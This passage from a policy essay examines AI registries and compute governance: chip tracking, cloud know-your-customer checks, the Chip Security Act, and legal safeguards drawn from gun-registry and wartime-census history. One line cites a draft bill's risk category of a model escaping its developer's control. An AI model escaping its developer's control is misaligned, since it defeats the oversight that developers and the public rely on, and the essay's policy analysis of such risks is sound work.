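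Notice before a training run helps more because no customers depend on the model yet, and nobody has a copy of its weights to leak or steal. If officials stopped the run then, hardly anyone outside the company would notice, whereas Lutnick's letter cut off paying customers overnight. Officials would still need legal power to stop the run, which the Commerce Department's proposed 2024 reporting rule did not give them.

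Quarterly notice can also come too late. The rule covered computing clusters that could in theory reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days, so a company could truthfully report that it had no plans, then start and finish a large run before its next report. A footnote in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) suggests covering clusters a tenth as fast:

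10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

That is a little longer than a quarter, so the list would include nearly every cluster that could finish such a run between two reports. It is also harder to tell when to intervene if a developer keeps training an existing model, because the new run may have no clear start date.

A registry of models and their weights would make it easier to restrict closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Officials could look up who controls a model and what it can do, then order that company to withdraw it. But once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the registry names only the publisher. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes trained models, along with data and algorithms, as inherently hard to control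 because they are easy to share. The government could make the publisher delete its own copy, but the other copies would still work. A registry of weights would therefore help most if developers had to give notice before publishing, while an order to one company could still stop the model from spreading.

### Why chips are easier to control

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. The first is that it is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. A cluster in the 2024 rule would contain about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations a second. Including cooling and other equipment, it would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

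Computing power is also excludable, since a supplier can refuse to supply a chip. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and multiply by their speed and the hours they ran. Finally, very few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government that could influence these three companies would not need to deal with every buyer.

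The paper connects these properties to three things governments might do. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation means influencing who builds which systems and when, which could include changing the overall pace of AI progress. Enforcement means making people comply with the rules. Visibility supports the other two. Inspectors can't enforce a cap on training if they don't know who owns enough chips to exceed it, and suppliers can't spot a buyer assembling a forbidden cluster if they don't know what chips the buyer already has.

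The paper gives an international chip registry as one example of visibility. Its examples of enforcement include physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, which would cap training, remote control of hardware, and a requirement that several parties agree before a risky run can start. The paper doesn't recommend any of these, and its authors disagree about which are desirable. But it puts a registry and a cap in the same plan more explicitly than proposals for model registries do.

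Detectability also reduces what a registry of the very largest clusters would add, because a 140-megawatt data centre is hard to hide. The first visibility measure in the paper is simply to estimate developers' capabilities from public information about their computing power. A registry would help more with a cluster of 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, such a cluster could still reach the American threshold in less than a year:

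10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

It would draw about 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre, so officials could easily overlook it. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take about eight years, and listing it would reveal little about frontier training.

### Checking who rents the chips

A list of chip owners leaves out the people who rent the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies check their largest customers the way banks check theirs. A cloud company would verify the identity of anyone using more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report customers who match a profile the government considers high-risk. It would also refuse customers the government has barred. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they would have most of the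 information they need.

This scheme would let the government stop a training run without disabling any chips. Egan and Heim point out that an exporter can't take back a chip it has shipped, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any stage. On the five-level scale, the reports are level 1, the identity checks are level 2, and barring a customer is a level 4 ban, so the scheme includes a restriction from the start. Egan and Heim also expect it to provide "the groundwork for domestic safety regulations". If a later law applied above a compute threshold, the cloud company would be a natural place to enforce it.

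A developer could try to evade the scheme by splitting its rented compute between two cloud companies, so those companies would have to share information. A larger gap is that Google, Meta and xAI can train on chips they own. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might extend to such companies, but leave the question for further research.

Their immediate concern was that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. They called better visibility of such rentals "an essential prerequisite to effective action". In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through overseas data centres, as Lau and colleagues report. It apparently did so without first building a general list of cloud customers, though such a list might make the rule much easier to enforce. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act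 would give the department authority over these rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

### A registry that could lead to permissions

In October 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, responded to the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule by asking for a chip registry. The request, in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), covers large clusters in the United States and the individual chips inside them. Chipmakers would report large sales, data centres would report the type and number of their chips, and developers would report which hardware they had used for training. Officials could then compare the three sets of reports and look for chips that someone had left out.

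Chaudhry also wanted a plan for checking the registry more directly, using on-chip features that verify a chip's location and use. With the right features, he writes, "future measures like licensing" could control what people do with the hardware. A chip would have permission for approved uses, and that permission could expire, or the authorities could revoke it if the owner did something unapproved or failed to report it.

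Of these proposals, only this one describes a route from a registry to something close to disabling chips. The route has at least three steps, because a list of serial numbers can't stop a chip from working. Engineers would have to build the permission system into the chips, and a government would need the legal power to withhold permission. A registry would make that power far more useful by letting officials choose which owner's chips to stop. The Commerce Department never issued its reporting rule, which was the first step in this plan.

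### Location checks on exported chips

The chip register closest to becoming law follows an existing restriction. American companies already need a licence to export advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers who have been evading this rule. Its first version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not force companies to fit location tracking or a remote off-switch.

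In June, the bill's sponsor offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a regular site inspection, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or an electronic location check.

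The electronic check works by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be farther away than:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret identification key onto another device.

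The text also creates an optional registry. The Commerce Department "may" keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and may require companies to supply the information. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, argues in the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. Here too, a supporter of the registry hopes it will make a later, probably stricter rule possible.

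None of this lets the department switch off a chip. The text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop the chip from working outside a set area), or to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. However, the text doesn't forbid the Secretary from doing either, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

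The bill also allows for stricter requirements later. Within two years of its passage, and then every year for three years, the department would have to study better mechanisms, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". It could then require some of them without a new vote in Congress. A later Secretary might try to read "unauthorized use" broadly enough to include a lock on the chip. But the department could also use the location checks to loosen controls. Under the bill, it would recommend where chips with such mechanisms could be exported more freely, and it could waive the requirements if they damage American competitiveness. Commercial drone operators accepted remote identification in return for a similar benefit.

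The checks would probably lead the government to refuse some export licences. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version of the bill to increase denials, though it thinks the penalties would affect very few additional people or companies. It estimates that the work would take ten more staff and $12 million over about five years. This is fairly direct evidence that better information about chips would mean more restrictions for particular buyers, but the government already has the power to refuse them licences.

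By early December 2026 the Act had not become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding it to the final defence bill, after House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of some of Nvidia's best chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If both pass, a single vote will have created the chip tracking and the ban, much as the EU's AI Act combined notification with enforcement powers.

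Nvidia has meanwhile begun to build part of a registry itself. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where the chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool, introduced in 2025, already covers more than 100,000 processors, and that the new checks are for Commerce Department audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The audits may soon give officials much of the information that an official chip registry would contain, which would make creating one matter less.

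### How a fixed threshold covers more models

A registry that uses a compute threshold grows as developers train larger models. In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. It also projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If that growth is steady, the number two years after 2026 will be:

10 × (200 ÷ 10)^(2/4) ≈ 45

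Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made a separate forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The third column below shows their 90 per cent ranges for the end of 2028. The figure of 50 to 80 models at the end of 2026 assumes steady growth from Epoch's count of 30 to either end of their 2028 range.

| Threshold | Models by the end of 2026 | Models by the end of 2028 | Added in two years |
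|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (European Union) | About 50 to 80 | 103 to 306 | About 50 to 225 |
| 10^26 (New York and California) | About 10 | 45 to 148 | About 35 to 140 |

These figures are rough, as both forecasts date from 2025 and the count for 2026 is uncertain because most leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. Even by the low estimates, the number of models above the European threshold will double in two years, and the number above the American one will more than quadruple.

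A longer registry would be more useful to a government that wanted to restrict AI. Officials can name the makers of the ten largest models without a registry, but probably not the maker of the two hundredth. If a legislature had attached a licence to the registration threshold, every model on the list would need a licence. A threshold that rises with the technology avoids most of these effects. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

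More efficient training works in the opposite direction. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if training a model takes 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026, training an equally capable one in 2028 will take 5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. The estimate is uncertain. If the halving takes 14 months, the slow end of their range, the later model would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would still be covered.

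So the list of registered models can grow without any new decision, while leaving out more of the models that legislators were originally worried about. A government that wanted to restrict everything as capable as today's frontier models would then have to lower the compute threshold or measure capability directly, and developers could see and oppose either change.

New York's revenue test slows the registry's growth further. The state registers companies, not models, so a developer that trains ten large models appears once. The $500 million threshold also keeps out universities and most start-ups, however much compute they use. But revenue can be a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. The threshold is also fixed, so more companies will cross it as the AI industry's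 revenue grows.

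## Can a law keep a registry from being used for restriction?

Legislators who want a registry but worry about how a later government might use it can write limits into the law that creates it. Each kind of limit has its own weakness.

| Safeguard | What it does | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on compiling a registry | Forbids officials to gather the records in one place | Leave them with private firms and ask for them one at a time |
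| Limits on use and sharing | Lets officials use an entry only for named purposes | Add a purpose, or interpret an old one broadly |
| Confidentiality | Keeps entries from the public | Pass them to other officials |
| Expiry date | Ends the duty unless legislators renew it | Renew it |
| Deletion | Makes officials destroy old records | Keep a copy, or collect the records again |
| No power to refuse | Makes officials accept any complete filing | Decide what counts as complete |
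| Court approval | Makes officials persuade a judge before they restrict anyone | Act under a different law |

### A ban on the list itself

When police recover a gun from a crime, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought it, then asks the wholesaler which shop it sold the gun to. The shop's records name the first retail buyer. Dealers have had to keep these records on their own premises since 1968, so that police can trace a gun without the government holding a list of owners.

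In 1978 ATF proposed that gun dealers send it quarterly sales reports. The reports would have left out private buyers' names, but opponents expected them to lead to registration, and Congress refused to fund the plan. *Firearms Data* (2016), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes how this refusal became a yearly ban on spending money to centralise dealers' records. Congress made the ban permanent in the 2012 budget.

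The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 banned new rules that would move dealers' records to a government facility or establish "any system of registration" of guns, owners or sales. Later laws forbid the FBI from building a registry from background checks and require it to destroy an approved buyer's details within 24 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024).

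Forty years after the 1986 Act banned a federal gun registry, the federal government still has no list of ordinary gun owners that it can search by name. But the ban doesn't cover machine guns, and several states have built registries from their own permit systems. Congress could also still restrict guns without a list, as it did with assault weapons in 1994.

The main dispute is about the records of gun dealers that have closed. The 1986 Act itself requires a dealer who closes without a successor to send those records to ATF. An earlier Senate version would have stopped officials from keeping them in one place or entering them into a computer, but Congress dropped that clause. By June 2025, ATF had about 1.3 billion images of these records, according to its *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026).

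ATF staff can find an image by the gun's serial number but not by the owner's name. *ATF's Illegal Gun Owner Registry* (Johnston, 2022), from the lobby group Gun Owners of America, calls the collection a searchable registry that breaks federal law. GAO had found the collection lawful in 2016, partly because ATF stored the pages as images whose text a computer could not search.

That is a much weaker practical barrier than it was in 1986. At a tenth of a cent a page, roughly what cloud services charge to turn pictures of text into searchable text, converting the whole collection would cost:

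1.3 × 10^9 × $0.001 = $1.3 million

Handwritten pages would cost more and produce errors. But the main obstacle to a search by name today is a 1996 law that forbids ATF to spend money on one.

ATF has not always obeyed the spending ban. GAO examined four of its data systems and found violations in two. In one, ATF had kept the electronic records of closed dealers on a single server. The other had held records from certain dealers in used guns under a programme that ran from 2007 to 2009. ATF cancelled that programme because it broke the ban, but didn't delete the data on 11,693 guns until March 2016, during the audit. A third system complied with the ban but contained more than 10,000 names that ATF's own policy required it to delete after two years. So the ban has stopped a general registry, but smaller breaches have lasted for years until an audit.

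The volume of records also depends on who is president. Dealers could destroy most sales records after 20 years until 2022, when the Biden administration made them keep everything until they closed. In May 2026 the Trump administration proposed a limit of 20 or 30 years, which would also apply to most of the records ATF holds. About 500 million of its images are more than 20 years old:

500 million ÷ 1.3 billion ≈ 38%

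Deleting old gun records would make some crimes harder to solve. In the 2024 fiscal year, 49,920 of 464,325 successful traces, or about 11 per cent, relied on records more than 20 years old, and about 6 per cent relied on records more than 30 years old. Parsons (2026) opposes the change for this reason in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by the gun-control group Everytown. Gun Owners of America considers the change inadequate, according to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026). The argument continued in November, when a House committee held a hearing on the records. Knighton (2026) covered the hearing for a gun-rights site in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*.

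### Registering without confessing

Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, people who had lawfully acquired a machine gun or sawn-off shotgun mostly did not have to register their possession of it separately. That requirement therefore fell mainly on people who had broken the law, and registering meant admitting this to the government. Miles Haynes, who was charged with possessing an unregistered gun, argued that the requirement violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

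In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the US Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to one. The government had asked the Court to save the registry by barring prosecutors from using the information registrants provided. The Court declined because Congress had evidently wanted prosecutors to have that information. The registry remained in force, but people like Haynes had a full defence.

Congress rewrote the Act that October. It moved the duty to register from the person holding a gun to whoever made, imported or transferred it. It also offered a 30-day amnesty to anyone with an unregistered gun and barred prosecutors from using a person's registration as evidence of a crime committed before or at the time of filing. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971), noting the government's assurance that it did not in practice share the records with other law enforcement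 agencies.

The ban on use has held, but it only covers offences that people had already committed when they registered. If Congress made it a crime to possess registered machine guns next year, an owner who kept one would be committing a new offence, and prosecutors could use the old entry to prove it. The justices in *Freed* refused to extend Fifth Amendment protection to future crimes. *Haynes* therefore offers almost no protection to someone who fears that registration will lead to confiscation.

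The registry has since lost much of its coverage for a different reason. Congress based the 1934 Act on its power to tax, and it recently cut the $200 tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns to zero. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the taxing power no longer authorized the registration of these items. ATF stopped requiring it nationwide on 9 October, according to the National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations*. But ATF called this a choice about enforcement, so a later director could try to reverse it. Dealers must also still keep records of these sales.

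### Census answers in wartime

In his proclamation for the 1940 census, President Roosevelt promised that nobody could come to harm by answering, and that the answers had nothing to do with enforcing any law. The law at the time allowed the Census Bureau to use the answers only for statistics. On 27 March 1942, 16 weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give census information to any federal agency for use in the war, regardless of other laws.

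The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson investigated what the Bureau did with this power. Their first major paper, *After Pearl Harbor* (2000), showed that the Bureau helped the army remove more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The Bureau began publishing counts of Japanese Americans within days of Pearl Harbor and later supplied figures for areas as small as city blocks. It also sent a senior statistician to California to help the army use the figures. In a 1943 report, the army called the census its most important source of information before the removal.

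None of this required the new law, because the confidentiality rule protected individuals and block counts contain no names. The army was planning to remove everyone in a group, so it mainly needed to know where they lived.

For decades the Bureau maintained that it had not given out names. In a 2007 paper, Seltzer and Anderson published evidence that it had. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, apparently because the Secret Service was investigating a threat to the president. The Commerce Department supplied 79 names within about a week, which was legal under the 1942 Act.

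Some officials had been ready to help before the law changed. Seltzer and Anderson quote the minutes of a January 1942 meeting at which the Bureau's director said that if the military found people missing from an area, he would help it check individuals. The census data made it easier to plan the removal, which the army and West Coast politicians wanted for other reasons, but did not cause it.

Limits on use sometimes hold in an emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI wanted to search its records of background checks to see whether people it had detained had bought guns. The Justice Department stopped it, saying the rules allowed officials to use those records only to audit the system. Gun owners had a powerful lobby and an Attorney General, John Ashcroft, who firmly supported gun rights, whereas Japanese Americans in 1942 had no comparable political support.

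### Expiry, deletion and filings nobody can refuse

The wartime census power lapsed in March 1947, too late to help the people it had exposed. An expiry date works better against a rule that loses support in quieter times. The 1994 assault weapons ban came with its own record-keeping duty, and both ended in 2004 because supporters couldn't get a renewal through Congress. But Congress repeatedly renewed several of the PATRIOT Act's temporary surveillance powers before they lapsed in 2020. If an AI registry expired after five years, its opponents could end it by blocking renewal, though the renewal debate would also give others a chance to add a licensing requirement.

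Deletion is harder to reverse than confidentiality, because a legislature can quickly repeal a confidentiality clause but can't restore destroyed records. However, officials have to carry out the deletion, and ATF was sometimes years late. Deletion also doesn't stop a government from wanting restrictions. Canada banned some rifles eight years after ordering the destruction of its records on them. Deletion would help most with a chip registry and very little with a list of large AI developers, which an official could rebuild from memory.

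A law that gives officials no power to refuse a filing works only if courts enforce it. American judges enforced such a limit on radio licences against Herbert Hoover until Congress gave regulators the power to refuse licences in 1927. China's written rules set a similar limit, but officials began to withhold approval of chatbots, and no company was in a position to challenge them. In New York, AI developers could sue if the state's new office rejected a complete statement, so the limit there should hold unless the legislature changes it.

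### What New York may share

New York's AI law protects companies' reports from the public much better than from other officials. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, nobody can use the state's public-records law to obtain a company's incident reports. The Act is also meant to protect a company's summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. DIGIT, the office that receives these documents, must limit which of its staff can see reports about internal use.

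But DIGIT may send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may consider trade secrets or national security first, but doesn't have to. The Act does not specify what the recipient may do with the documents or require the recipient to be part of New York's government.

Suppose a developer tells DIGIT that an unreleased model can break into bank networks. DIGIT could forward the summary to the US Commerce Department, which could cite it in a letter like the one that stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026. The sharing clause would not prevent this. Some sharing is useful because it lets DIGIT warn the officials who protect banks. A narrower clause could let officials use the summary to fix vulnerabilities but not as evidence for a licence requirement.

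Courts are unlikely to add such a limit themselves. The Supreme Court held in 1906 that companies have no right against self-incrimination, so *Haynes* wouldn't help OpenAI or Anthropic, though it might help an individual who had to register smuggled chips.

The registration statement needs less protection because it contains so little information, which is a safeguard as long as DIGIT doesn't lengthen the form.

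### A judge before a ban

Anthropic's draft federal bill would give officials plenty of information and limit what they could do with it. Large developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to tell it about certain imminent dangers.

According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if all of these conditions were met:

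1. The model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
3. The Commerce Department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and the judge agrees.

No other federal agency could suspend a model. Leading developers have disclosed no incident that caused harm on this scale, but the test concerns future risk, so the government could act before such harm occurs.

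Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 threatened harm on that scale. A judge who also heard Anthropic's reply, that a competitor's model could find the same software flaws, might well have refused the request or at least narrowed it.

The limit's effect depends largely on whether it also covers the Commerce Department's existing powers, since the department used export law in June even though the White House had disclaimed licensing. Anthropic's bill would need to explicitly rule out that use of export law. Otherwise, a Commerce Secretary could send another letter without going before a judge.

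Anthropic's lawsuits show why the timing of court review matters. The company had been fighting the Defense Department since February over being labeled a "supply chain risk". A judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, but an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk. On 27 August the California court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The June export controls lasted only 18 days, so an ordinary lawsuit could easily have outlasted them.

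Approval in advance avoids this delay, but it may not be a strict check. The American court that reviews applications for secret intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of almost 34,000 between 1979 and 2012. The court's defenders reply that this count leaves out weak applications that the government withdrew or rewrote. The court normally hears only the government's side. Judges would be a better check on AI restrictions if developers could see and answer the evidence, at least through lawyers with security clearance.

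Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own products hard to block. Yet in June its chief executive compared AI with cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals (Quartz, 2026). New aircraft designs and drugs need official approval before sale, so the company is asking for lighter control than two of those industries face.

### Binding the next legislature

An ordinary statute can't prevent its own repeal. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next, and in 1942 Congress removed the census protection in one section of a long bill. Only a constitutional rule is safe from repeal by an ordinary majority, which is why Congress had to rewrite the gun registry law after *Haynes* instead of overruling the Court.

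The reply is that a safeguard can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Take the voter from earlier, who values a registry at 2 and would lose 30 from a ban. Suppose the registry would raise the chance of a ban by 10 percentage points without a safeguard, and that the safeguard would prevent four in ten of those extra bans because their supporters couldn't win the vote to repeal it. Her expected loss would be:

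without the safeguard: 0.10 × 30 = 3

with the safeguard: 0.06 × 30 = 1.8

She should oppose the registry without the safeguard and support it with the safeguard. But if most bans follow a frightening event, legislators will probably vote on repealing the safeguard in the same week as they vote on the ban. If the safeguard then prevented only one in ten bans, her expected loss would be 2.7, and she should oppose the registry even with the safeguard. She could therefore accept a registry she should have blocked, because its safeguard looked strong in a calm year.

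Safeguards are also more likely to last if somebody has the money and motive to defend them. Gun groups, for example, watch ATF closely enough to object to how it stores old sales forms. The largest AI developers could watch over a clause that protects them in the same way. A student who owns a few registered chips, or a small group that publishes free models, would have more trouble noticing that a legislature was about to repeal a clause that protects them.
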